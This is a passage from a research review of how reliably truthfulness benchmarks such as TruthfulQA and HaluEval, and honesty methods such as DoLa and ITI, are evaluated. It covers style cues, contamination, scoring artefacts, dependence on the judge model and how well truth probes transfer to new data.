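The result, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 476 of the 790 pairs. The six-feature classifier is 52.2% accurate on this set, with an AUC of 0.528, so the cues are still slightly predictive. The set ranks models much as the full benchmark does, with a rank correlation of 0.915 across 14 open models. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. The 14 models range from very small to 14 billion parameters, and a ranking of such different models is easier to preserve than a ranking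 of models that perform similarly.

Pruning also changes the mix of questions. It keeps 78 of the 100 pairs in the Misconceptions category, but only 6 of 22 on superstitions, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 1 of 10 on politics. A better score on TruthfulQA-476 is less likely to come from these six cues, but the set also contains relatively few of the questions that people get wrong because the correct answer is "nothing happens".

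Other cues may remain. Chandak and colleagues tested GoldenSwag, a subset of the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag that leaves out questions with various flaws. Models prompted with only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but a model trained on only the options did better, scoring 93% compared with 87%.

### Probes under flipped cues

Namjoo and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on TruthfulQA depend on these cues, using 131 new pairs in which the cues are reversed. The true answers are short, plain assertions, while the false ones are longer, open with a negation and contain a hedge. One example from their instructions begins "Nothing rivals carrots for sharper night vision", which sounds like a debunking but asserts the myth. A second set of 131 pairs covers neutral factual topics, with answers written without regard to style. A language model wrote both sets,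 another checked them, and the researchers verified every pair.

They then took nine existing models, left them unchanged, and trained a logistic classifier on each one's internal representation of TruthfulQA answers. These classifiers are probes in all but name. The table shows how often they preferred the true answer (in %, chance is 50%):

| Model | Flipped cues, trained on all 790 pairs | Flipped cues, trained on 476 random pairs | Flipped cues, trained on TruthfulQA-476 | Neutral topics, trained on all 790 pairs |
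|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 24.2 | 45.0 | 63.4 |
| BGE-large | 34.4 | 34.7 | 45.8 | 64.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 33.2 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 44.4 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 45.6 | 73.3 | 53.4 |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 | 64.1 |

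With 131 pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost 9 percentage points, so only the first two models are clearly below chance when trained on the full benchmark. For those two, the classifier evidently relied more on style than on truth. Training on TruthfulQA-476 improved scores by a statistically significant amount for five of the nine models (the first four and ModernBERT-base). The smaller training set cannot explain the improvement, because random subsets of the same size did not help these five.

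The flipped pairs are an extreme test. Few people write like that, and an automatic check flagged 40 of the 111 pairs made after the pilot round because restyling might have changed the false answer's claim. Namjoo and colleagues kept these pairs after checking them against sources. Still, Llama-3.2-3B's classifier scored a respectable 63.4% on neutral topics but ranked the false answer higher almost three times out of four when the cues were reversed.

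### What a steering vector might learn

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) gives a theoretical justification for ITI's truth directions, which run from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. The justification assumes that a question's true and false answers differ only in truthfulness, but TruthfulQA's answers also differ in other ways.

Suppose that truth shifts a head's activation by a vector u, and that an opening negation shifts it by v. If the two effects simply add up, the difference between the averages is

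u + (0.25 − 0.06)v = u + 0.19v.

If v is five times as long as u, almost half of the "truth direction" is about negation. Averaging over more pairs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the negation term. Fitting on one half of the benchmark and testing on the other doesn't remove it either. ITI could also favour the wrong heads, because a head that responds only to negation would still classify answers better than chance.

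Steering along such a direction would push the model towards negative answers, which could raise even its free-form score. One TruthfulQA question is what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake, and the right answer is that nothing happens. A model more likely to write "Nothing happens" would get this right, but it would also be more likely to give that answer to someone asking about staring at the Sun, which can damage the eyes.

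The pairs and the probes are direct evidence of a cue, but its effect on steering is inferred. Namjoo and colleagues did not steer any model, and most of their classifiers used a model's final layer averaged over the whole text, whereas ITI uses individual heads at the last token. No published experiment appears to have tested ITI itself for this cue. One could fit ITI on TruthfulQA-476 and on random subsets of the same size, then compare the results on questions whose true answer is "yes". Li and colleagues published LLaMA-7B's answers with and without ITI, so a simpler first check would be to count how many more answers begin with a negation under ITI.

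Experiments on other behaviours show that steering vectors can pick up irrelevant features. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) extracted vectors from multiple-choice prompts and found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. For some datasets, much of the variation in the effect depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the desired option was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had randomised the letters. For other datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

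*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* still uses TruthfulQA pairs to build its truthfulness vector, joining each question to a correct or an incorrect answer, much as ITI does. DoLa is less exposed to style cues because it is not trained on the answers. Such cues could affect it only through the choice of layers, or if contrasting layers happened to favour words like "nothing".

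### Answer length in HaluEval

HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in generated text. In its question-answering part, the model gets background knowledge, a question and a candidate answer, and has to decide whether the answer is hallucinated. Kurzeja found that a rule using only the answer's length, which calls every answer longer than 27 characters a hallucination, is right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%. Similar rules reach 82.6% on HaluEval's dialogues and 67.4% on its summaries, also well above GPT-3.5.

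In the question-answering part of HaluEval, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, according to Namjoo and colleagues. Their six features give an AUC of 0.973, the highest of all the benchmarks they examined. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from this part of HaluEval, with the original labels. In MedHallu, a medical benchmark, the six features give an AUC of 0.821, and length only partly explains this.

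A probe trained on HaluEval could therefore score above 90% by measuring length, and the score would hold up under cross-validation. Using HaluEval as a second benchmark for a method fitted on TruthfulQA is safer in this respect, because the length cues are reversed. TruthfulQA's true answers are slightly longer than its false ones (9.4 words against 8.6), so a preference for longer answers learned there would lower the method's score on HaluEval. But a method that favoured short answers for any other reason would appear very good at avoiding hallucinations on HaluEval.

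### TruthfulQA questions in training data

Training data can also include TruthfulQA's questions. The best-documented case is UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts, some of them taken from TruthfulQA. Each prompt comes with several model-written answers that GPT-4 rated. Developers use the collection for preference training, in which a model learns to give the higher-rated answers.

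*UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a search for overlaps with three test sets found 48 contaminated examples, and it advises researchers to check their own benchmarks. The search looked for matching runs of 13 words or tokens, so it would probably have missed a question as short as "Where is Walt Disney's body?" even if it had included TruthfulQA.

Researchers noticed the overlap within months. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) left out TruthfulQA scores in *Camels in a Changing Climate* when comparing models trained on UltraFeedback, including their own. *RLHF progress*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, notes that two affected models, Zephyr-β and Tülu 2 DPO, had some of the best TruthfulQA scores in their class. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a thread on a public leaderboard's discussion page, natolambert warned of a probable "not realistic boost in performance".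 The maintainers asked for a list of affected models and later closed the thread for inactivity.

When researchers measured the effect, the leaked questions turned out not to be the main reason for the high scores. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, gave the same 13-billion-parameter model preference training on different data, and measured the share of its free-form TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative:

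| Preference data | Examples | TruthfulQA score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.6 |
| UltraFeedback's TruthfulQA questions only | 811 | 55.7 |
| UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA questions | 60,908 | 69.3 |
| HH-RLHF, human ratings of chatbot answers | 158,530 | 65.6 |
| StackExchange, answers from web forums | 500,000 | 67.4 |

Training on the leaked questions alone did not raise the score, while training on UltraFeedback without them raised it by 12.7 percentage points. But 811 questions may be too few to change a model much, whatever they contain. A better test would train the model on all of UltraFeedback with and without those questions, but the table doesn't include that comparison. The table also covers only one model, and longer or more intensive training could increase memorisation.

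Like other leaks into a model's training text, this one would also help the baseline, so it is less likely to inflate an honesty method's gain than test questions in the data used to fit the method, such as an adapter's training set.

The overlap has persisted in some training datasets and shrunk in others. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) trains on all of UltraFeedback's prompts and lists TruthfulQA among their sources. *SmolTulu* (2024) checked a newer preference dataset and reports a TruthfulQA contamination rate of 0.61%, which would correspond to five of the 817 questions. Outsiders cannot run such a check on models whose developers keep the training data secret. They usually test these models on altered questions instead, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that unstable scores on such questions do not prove contamination.

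## Re-running the decoding methods on newer models under controls

The published gains of DoLa and ITI came almost entirely from the original LLaMA models and models built on them. When other researchers ran the two methods on newer models, most of the gains disappeared. DoLa's gains disappeared even though the researchers chose its settings using the test questions, so lucky tuning is a poor explanation for the original gains, and the scoring and the choice of model mattered more.

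The two main re-tests used different answer formats and different types of model. Da Silva and colleagues scored DoLa on multiple-choice tests, using models that had not been trained to follow instructions. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, by Ao Sun, who also wrote *CHAIR*, scored free-form answers from instruction-tuned models.

### DoLa on ten models

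Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on LLaMA-7B and on nine models that Chuang and colleagues had not tested. Each prompt contained six example questions with correct answers. Da Silva and colleagues did not evaluate free-form answers, so their results do not directly test DoLa's headline gain of 12 to 17 percentage points.

For each model, they first tried four groups of candidate layers with DoLa's usual cut-off of a tenth. They kept the group with the highest MC1 and then tried five other cut-offs, one of which was no cut-off at all. They did the same for the news questions in FACTOR, using accuracy. The table shows the best setting for each model (in %, without DoLa first, with it second):

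| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 19 → 28 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 18 → 23 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 21 → 21 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 24 → 24 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 19 → 19 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 30 → 30 | 69 → 68 |
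| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 27 → 27 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 28 → 28 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 33 → 30 | 82 → 82 |

Among the nine new models, only Pythia gained clearly on TruthfulQA, and its FACTOR score fell by 3 percentage points. MC1 stayed the same on five of the others and fell on three.

The 1.8 pp gain in MC1 for Qwen 2 7B in the appendix's more detailed table probably comes from a copying error, because the model's baseline there matches one of the DoLa settings to four decimal places on all three scores. The baselines for the two 70B models also differ by about 2 pp between the tables, but neither table shows an MC1 gain for them.

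Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa fails because newer models do not build up facts gradually. In the Olympia example, DoLa needs an earlier layer where the probability of "Seattle" has already risen but that of "Olympia" has not. When they tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers across layers, both usually stayed low and then rose sharply at the same late layer. Subtracting an earlier layer then removes about as much from the right answer as from the wrong one.

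### The missing normalisation

DoLa's multiple-choice scores on LLaMA-7B were also partly an artefact of how answers were scored. The usual score for a reference answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Chuang and colleagues instead summed DoLa's contrast F(x), without applying the softmax that would have made it a log-probability.

An extreme case shows what this does. Suppose the earlier layer has no information and gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, 1/V. Then, leaving aside the cut-off,

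F(x) = log( q_N(x) / (1/V) ) = log q_N(x) + log V.

Applying a softmax cancels the constant log V, so DoLa returns exactly the original model's probabilities. Without the softmax, each token adds an extra log V to the answer's score, which is about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000. Suppose a five-token answer has a log-probability of −10 and an eight-token answer has −16. The short answer should rank well above the long one, but the extra terms change the scores to about 42 and 67, so the long answer ranks first.

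Real layers are not perfectly flat, but some of the results closely resemble this case. With the softmax, DoLa matched the baseline to within 0.1 pp on all three TruthfulQA scores for both Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B. Without it, DoLa's MC2 was 15 pp above the baseline on Mistral and 22 pp above it on OLMo.

Da Silva and colleagues confirmed the length effect with a placebo. They took the plain model's raw scores, shifted them so that they were all positive, added 20 to each and summed them without a softmax. This contrasts no layers and adds no information about truth, but it rewards length. The MC2 scores (in %) were:

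| Model | Plain model | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Plain model with length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 39.6 | 39.5 | 61.2 | 51.9 |

They picked 20 because it raised the scores most, so the scores in the last column are somewhat inflated. Even so, a bonus for length matched or beat unnormalised DoLa on most of these models. The bonus helps because TruthfulQA's true answers tend to be slightly longer than its false ones.

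With a large enough bonus, the longest reference answer gets nearly all the probability. MC2 then mostly measures how often the longest answer is true, which is the same for all models that share a tokenizer. This would explain why the original MC2 scores that Chuang and colleagues reported for DoLa lie between 62.3% and 64.9% for all four sizes of LLaMA, although the baselines range from 40.6% to 49.5%. Later work may have used the same scoring. *LayerCake* (2025), a paper on a rival method, lists MC2 scores for DoLa of 63.3% to 64.6% on three newer Llama models. For two of them, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, Da Silva and colleagues found 43.9% and 48.8% with the softmax.

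About half of DoLa's MC2 gain on LLaMA-7B remains under the corrected scoring, as does its MC1 gain. But the MC1 gain depends on the cut-off. With DoLa's usual cut-off of 0.1, MC1 was 25.5%, about the same as the baseline, and it reached 31.8% only with no cut-off.

The cut-off helps when the model generates text because it keeps out absurd words. But when the evaluator scores a fixed answer, one unlikely token is enough to ruin the whole answer's score. Chuang and colleagues report a cut-off of a tenth but may not have applied it when scoring fixed answers. Their MC3 of 28.2% for LLaMA-7B with the softmax is close to the 28.0% that Da Silva and colleagues got without the cut-off, and far from the 19.3% they got with it.

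Plain LLaMA-7B with the length bonus also reached an MC1 of 31.8%, so a gain of 6 percentage points on this test is weak evidence that a method has brought out hidden knowledge. The result does not prove that DoLa's own gain comes from length, since the softmax removes the constant bonus.

### Tuning on the test questions did not bring the gains back

Da Silva and colleagues tried nine settings per model and chose the one with the highest MC1 score on the full benchmark, with no separate validation questions. If the nine settings were equally good and their errors independent, the chosen setting's score would overstate its true performance by about 2.4 pp on average. The actual bias is smaller because the settings are similar, but it should still be positive. Even with a selection procedure that favours the method, eight of the nine new models showed no gain in MC1.

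The same search on the same questions produced a gain of 6 percentage points on LLaMA-7B and none on most other models. This is evidence against selection as a cause of the original gains, because if lucky settings could produce a gain that large, they should have done so on other models too. Chuang and colleagues also had less chance of finding a lucky setting for LLaMA-7B, since they chose between only two groups of layers.

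It does not rule out selection at an earlier stage. A method developed on one family of models can end up suited to that family, just as it can end up suited to a particular set of questions. Detecting this requires testing the method on new models, because LLaMA-7B would probably improve on new questions too.

### Fifteen methods on an instruction-tuned model

Sun tested whether inference-time methods still help the kind of model people now use, mainly using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama-3.3-70B labeled each answer as true or not and as informative or not, and the score is the share of answers that are both.

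Besides DoLa and ITI, Sun tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's predictions from the main model's, and TRACE-LD, a small trained adapter that corrects the model's next-token scores. Sun also tested self-critique prompting, in which the model reviews and revises its first answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which it reasons before answering.

The simplest alternative was to change the temperature, a standard setting that controls how randomly the program picks tokens. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of 0. At 0.3, the program occasionally picks a token other than the most probable one.

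| Method | Questions | Greedy (%) | Method (%) | Difference (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 | |
| ITI, best of four settings | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 | |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 | |
| TRACE-LD | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 to +1.1 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 | −1.6 to +3.5 |
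| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |
| Chain of thought | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 | |

All seven DoLa settings scored between 58.0% and 60.0%, below greedy decoding. Reporting the best of them favours DoLa, as in the other re-test. Temperature 0.3 changed the marks on 14% of the questions. If DoLa and ITI changed about as many, the margin of error would be roughly ±5 pp for DoLa on 200 questions and ±7 pp for ITI on 100. These results are therefore hard to reconcile with gains of 12 pp or more on this model, but DoLa could still raise the score by 3 or 4 pp.

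Sun had to rewrite both methods because DoLa's official code does not run on Llama 3. A mistake in a reimplementation looks the same as a method that doesn't work. This is less of a worry for DoLa, since Da Silva and colleagues independently found no gain on the base version of the same model. The ITI result is weaker. The conference version of Sun's paper lists strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, of which 1 did best, whereas Li and colleagues used 15 on LLaMA-7B. Newer models may need a different strength, and the two scales are comparable only if Sun, like Li and colleagues, multiplied by the spread of the activations.

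The temperature result shows that small tests can mislead. On the first 100 questions, temperature 0.3 scored 2 pp above greedy decoding and TRACE-LD scored 1 pp above it. A developer who compared TRACE-LD only with greedy decoding might have reported a small success, but on all 817 questions TRACE-LD fell to 2 pp below greedy decoding. Temperature 0.3 improved the marks on 61 questions and lowered them on 53. That difference is easily within chance, so temperature 0.3 is not a better honesty method, but it takes no extra effort and does at least as well as the methods designed for honesty.

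The TRACE-LD adapter was trained on 512 HaluEval examples and none from TruthfulQA. Sun found that it changed 15.3% of token choices in a sample of 2,946, and that more than half of the changed tokens were function words such as articles and prepositions. A built-in gate was meant to limit corrections to risky moments, but it stayed almost fully open. The adapter was evidently disturbing the text generally rather than correcting facts. Further tuning seems unlikely to change this, because ten variants scored between 1.5 pp below and 4.0 pp above greedy decoding, on samples too small to tell these results apart.

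Contrastive decoding mostly made answers less informative. As Sun raised the strength of the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, while the share of truthful answers stayed between 84% and 93% with no clear trend. The share that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Sun tested most of these settings on only 50 questions, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to chance.

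Chain of thought gained much more. Longer answers do not explain the gain, since a version that asked for one or two sentences scored 75.0% on the same 200 questions with answers less than half as long as the greedy ones. Another version, which told the model to act as a fact-checker, scored 80.2% on the full benchmark, 19.1 pp above greedy decoding (interval 15.7 to 22.5). Sun excludes this result from the main comparison because the prompt tells the model to evaluate common beliefs, which is what TruthfulQA tests. The prompt would presumably also work on new questions about misconceptions, so its gain could be statistically solid and still largely specific to the benchmark.

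### The same answers under different judges

All of these scores depend on one judge model. Sun therefore kept the answers fixed and had other models mark them by the same written criteria: Alibaba's Qwen-235B and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For the adapter, Llama-3.3-70B also marked the answers a second time. The differences are from greedy decoding, with 95% intervals, on all 817 questions:

| Judge | Greedy (%) | TRACE-LD (pp) | Self-critique (pp) |
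|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, original marks | 61.1 | −2.0 (−4.9 to +1.1) | +3.1 (+0.5 to +5.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, second run | 63.2 | +1.0 (−2.0 to +3.9) | |
| Qwen-235B | 50.6 | −1.5 (−4.5 to +1.6) | +2.7 (+0.1 to +5.3) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | −2.3 (−5.6 to +1.0) | −3.9 (−6.5 to −1.5) |

The same greedy answers scored anywhere from 39.4% to 63.2%. This 24 pp range is wider than most gains reported for honesty methods. Even rerunning the same judge did not exactly reproduce its original scores, possibly because the original program could fall back on a simple rule when a request to the judge failed, while the new one retries the request.

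The comparison between the adapter and greedy decoding changed little with the choice of judge, and the difference was not significant under any judge. In all four sets of marks, informativeness fell by 2.2 to 4.4 percentage points, and truthfulness showed no consistent change.

For self-critique, the choice of judge reversed the conclusion. Most of the disagreement concerns revisions that were longer than the first answer. Sun's program allowed 128 new tokens for the first answer and 256 for the revision. As a result, 595 of the first answers stopped in mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. Some revisions also contained remarks such as "Here is the revised answer:". Splitting the results by length gives the following differences from the first answers:

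| Revisions | Number | Llama-3.3-70B (pp) | Qwen-235B (pp) | GPT-6 Astra (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the first answer | 382 | −1.0 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| Longer than the first answer | 408 | +7.1 | +4.2 | −7.4 |

The other 27 revisions were unchanged or had the same number of words. On the shorter revisions, no judge found a significant difference, so self-critique's apparent benefit comes almost entirely from answers that got longer.

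Sun suggests that a strict judge may penalise longer answers because one false claim makes the whole answer untruthful. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with three claims would be fully true 73% of the time and one with six claims 53% of the time. A more lenient judge might overlook a minor error and reward the completed explanation. The data cannot confirm this, because length, completeness and the introductory remarks mostly occur together.

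No human marked the answers, so we can't tell which judge is right. GPT-6 Astra is the newest of the three, but the two added judges only partly agreed with each other. Their kappa for truthfulness on the adapter comparison was 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chain of thought's larger gain has not been checked with the added judges, because Sun could not recover the answers.

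Measuring judge effects also requires large samples. In an earlier comparison on 100 questions, Qwen-235B as judge scored the adapter 21 pp below greedy decoding, which the conference version cites as a striking case of judge dependence. On the stored answers to all 817 questions, the same judge scored it only 1.5 pp below. The individual records of the earlier comparison are missing, so the reason for the discrepancy is unknown.

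### Training the adapter on test questions

In Sun's best-known contrast, the adapter appeared to gain 7.5 percentage points when its training data overlapped with 27% of the TruthfulQA questions, but it lost 2.0 points without overlap and under the full set of controls. The conference version presents leakage as a main reason for such differences.

Leakage could produce a gain of that size. If 27% of the tested questions were in the training data and only those questions benefited, they would have to improve by about 28 pp, which is plausible for memorised answers. But the two figures come from different protocols, so the 9.5 pp difference reflects more than the overlap.

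A separate experiment varied the overlap more systematically, on 200 questions, and found nothing of the kind:

| Training data | Overlap with TruthfulQA | Difference from greedy (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0% | +1.5 |
| Similar questions, none from the test | 0% | +1.0 |
| TruthfulQA questions | 5% | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA questions | 15% | −0.5 |
| TruthfulQA questions | 27% | −1.5 |

Scores were slightly lower when there was more overlap. The conference version interprets this as evidence that contamination hurts performance, but differences of 1 or 2 pp on 200 questions are too small to establish any trend. The series also used a simpler version of the adapter, which takes only the model's output scores as input and may be less able to memorise answers. The latest version of the paper says more cautiously that these estimates do not isolate a contamination mechanism.

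Leakage remains a risk for any method that learns from TruthfulQA, but these experiments do not show how much it inflates scores. A clearer test would compare a single adapter's gain on the questions it was trained on with its gain on held-out questions.

### Re-tests by developers of rival methods

Sun worked alone, and much of the evidence outside the three full-benchmark comparisons comes from small samples or incomplete logs. Other results on similar models are therefore valuable, though most come from teams promoting their own methods.

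Wang and colleagues ran both DoLa and ITI on six chat models while testing TruthFlow. The changes from greedy decoding were:

| Model | DoLa, true\*informative (pp) | ITI, true\*informative (pp) | DoLa, MC1 (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.2 | −1.5 | −7.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | −2.0 | −5.4 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | +2.9 | +1.4 | −7.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | −1.6 | −3.3 | −11.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +1.0 | −5.7 | −10.0 |
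| Gemma 2 9B | +2.9 | +3.1 | −4.7 |

On free-form answers, the average change was +0.7 pp for DoLa and −1.9 pp for ITI, which fits Sun's results reasonably well. The large losses in MC1 are more surprising, since Da Silva and colleagues found that scores mostly did not change after tuning. One possible explanation is a cut-off, which also lowered MC1 on several models in their tests.

The main counter-evidence is a test of ITI in *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024), another paper on contrasting predictions. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model Sun used, ITI raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 44.6% to 66.1%. DoLa had almost no effect.

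The result may differ from Sun's because the baselines differ. In the tests by Gema and colleagues, the unsteered model replied "I have no comment" to 43.9% of the questions, and ITI reduced this to 25.5%. In one of Sun's runs, only 7.5% of the greedy answers contained that phrase. A method that makes a model answer more often has far more to gain when the model starts with many refusals. The judge is also questionable. It rated 63.9% of the unsteered answers as informative although 43.9% were refusals, and since these add up to more than 100%, it must have rated some refusals as informative.

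ITI also raised the share of truthful answers from 80.7% to 87.5%, so fewer refusals don't fully explain the improvement. But on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the larger model in the same family, ITI lowered the combined score from 66.5% to 56.9%.

Multiple-choice results for ITI are more consistent. Gema and colleagues found that it raised MC1 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 39.4% to 43.7%, and *Lower Layers Matter* (2024) reports a similar 43.4%. Wang and colleagues found a smaller gain on the same model, from 32.8% to 35.5%. ITI may therefore still help this model, at least on the benchmark that supplies ITI's directions. *Lower Layers Matter* also reports significant improvements from DoLa, which neither of the other teams found in MC1.

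Research on models that process images has found a similar problem. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examines contrastive decoding on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in a picture. With greedy decoding, the contrast only pushed answers towards "yes", which helped when a model answered "no" too often. With random sampling, the gain came largely from the cut-off, which made sampling behave like greedy decoding. Simple tricks unrelated to hallucination achieved comparable scores.

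*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) also finds that the contrast carries no information about whether a model is hallucinating, whichever layer it comes from. DoLa's comparison on TruthfulQA already used greedy decoding as the baseline, so the sampling explanation does not apply there. The push towards "yes" more closely resembles DoLa's length bonus, because each shifts all answers in one direction that happens to suit the benchmark.

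### Whether instruction tuning now supplies the gains

Most of these results are compatible with the original papers' claims. LLaMA-7B was a raw text predictor that often repeated popular misconceptions, and DoLa or ITI may really have made it more truthful. Developers now train models to give helpful and accurate answers, which may correct the same errors before an inference-time method is applied. Sun considers this interpretation plausible but did not test it.

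In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, preference training alone raised one model's TruthfulQA score by almost 13 percentage points, even without the leaked questions. DoLa kept part of its multiple-choice gain on LLaMA-7B under the corrected scoring, so the original result was not simply an accident of tuning. None of these re-tests applied ITI to a base model, so they don't bear on its original gain on LLaMA-7B.

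Instruction tuning cannot fully explain DoLa's failures, however, because Da Silva and colleagues tested only base models and DoLa failed on most of them. The two exceptions, Pythia and LLaMA-7B, were trained on about 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens, while the others with published figures were trained on at least 2 trillion. More training might remove the pattern that DoLa needs, but the amount of text cannot fully explain the failures either, because OLMo already showed the late, simultaneous rise in probabilities after only 100 billion tokens.

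ITI's largest gain also complicates the defence. It came on Alpaca, which already had some instruction tuning, and was more than twice the gain on plain LLaMA-7B. If later training now supplies what ITI once added, it must supply something that Alpaca's fairly light training did not.

Newer models still have room for improvement. Chain of thought gained 12 percentage points on the same model, and with the same judge, for which DoLa showed no benefit. Under GPT-6 Astra's stricter marking, more than 60% of the greedy answers failed, and the adapter still did not help. Testing whether instruction tuning has replaced the older gains would require running the same ITI code, with the same questions and judge, on a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

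## How truth probes perform on data they were not trained on

ITI steers a model along directions that separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones. If those directions track something other than truth, steering along them is unlikely to make the model more truthful elsewhere. Researchers can check this without steering by training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. Results on the second dataset range from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Selection on the benchmark seems to explain little of this spread. Most of the failures seem more likely to come from probes that relied on cues in the training data or learned something narrower than truth.

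### Fitting a probe

To fit a probe, a researcher runs the model over N labelled texts and records the activations at one layer and one token. This gives a vector hᵢ for each text, with a label yᵢ of +1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. Logistic regression then finds the weights θ and the constant b that minimise

(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The first part is large when texts fall on the wrong side of the boundary between true and false. The second part, regularisation, keeps the weights small so the probe relies less on quirks of individual examples. The vector θ is the probe's truth direction, and the score of a new text is θ·h + b.

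The usual measure is the AUROC, also called the AUC, which is the share of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones.

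The formula does not specify which layer and token to read, how large λ should be, which training set to use, or the threshold above which a text's score counts as true. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. A probe can rank new statements perfectly and still classify all of them as true if the new dataset shifts every score above the threshold.

The other choices matter a great deal. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained probes to detect responses that the documents supplied with a question do not support. Their probes read the activations of a separate "observer" model that did not write the response. The table shows the range of AUROCs over four observers:

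| Choice | Weaker option | Stronger option |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | the last: 0.668–0.736 | one near the middle: 0.733–0.803 |
| Token | the second-last: 0.632–0.703 | average over the response: 0.733–0.803 |
| Regularisation | default strength: 0.786–0.851 | strength tuned on training data: 0.886–0.900 |

(The first two rows come from a smaller experiment and are not comparable with the third.)

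A researcher who compares this many options on test data could easily select one that scored well by chance. Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on the same 2,700 test responses. To estimate part of the resulting bias, they picked the best of 84 combinations on a random half of the responses, scored it on the other half, and repeated this 400 times. Selection inflated the winner's AUROC by only 0.002 on average. But the 84 combinations were similar (four observers, each with 21 ways of weighting the probe against another detector), so their scores were unlikely to differ much by chance. A more varied search could inflate the score more.

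### Reading a transfer table

A transfer table has a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. Here is an invented example:

| Trained on | Tested on city facts | Tested on sums |
|---|---|---|
| City facts | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Sums | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The entries on the diagonal use held-back examples from the training dataset. The city probe falls from 0.98 on cities to 0.60 on sums, but comparing scores within the sums column is more useful. A probe trained on sums scores 0.95 there, so the activations contain the information and the city probe reads them along the wrong direction. If the sums probe had scored only 0.62, it would be more likely that no linear probe can read the truth of sums from this model.

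Adaptive overfitting is one possible cause of the drop to 0.60. The researcher may have picked a layer that happened to suit those particular city facts, in which case the probe would also do worse on new city facts. Two other possible causes would not lower the score on new city facts. The true statements about cities may have contained more familiar country names, or the probe may have learned to detect successful recall of a fact, which matters less for sums.

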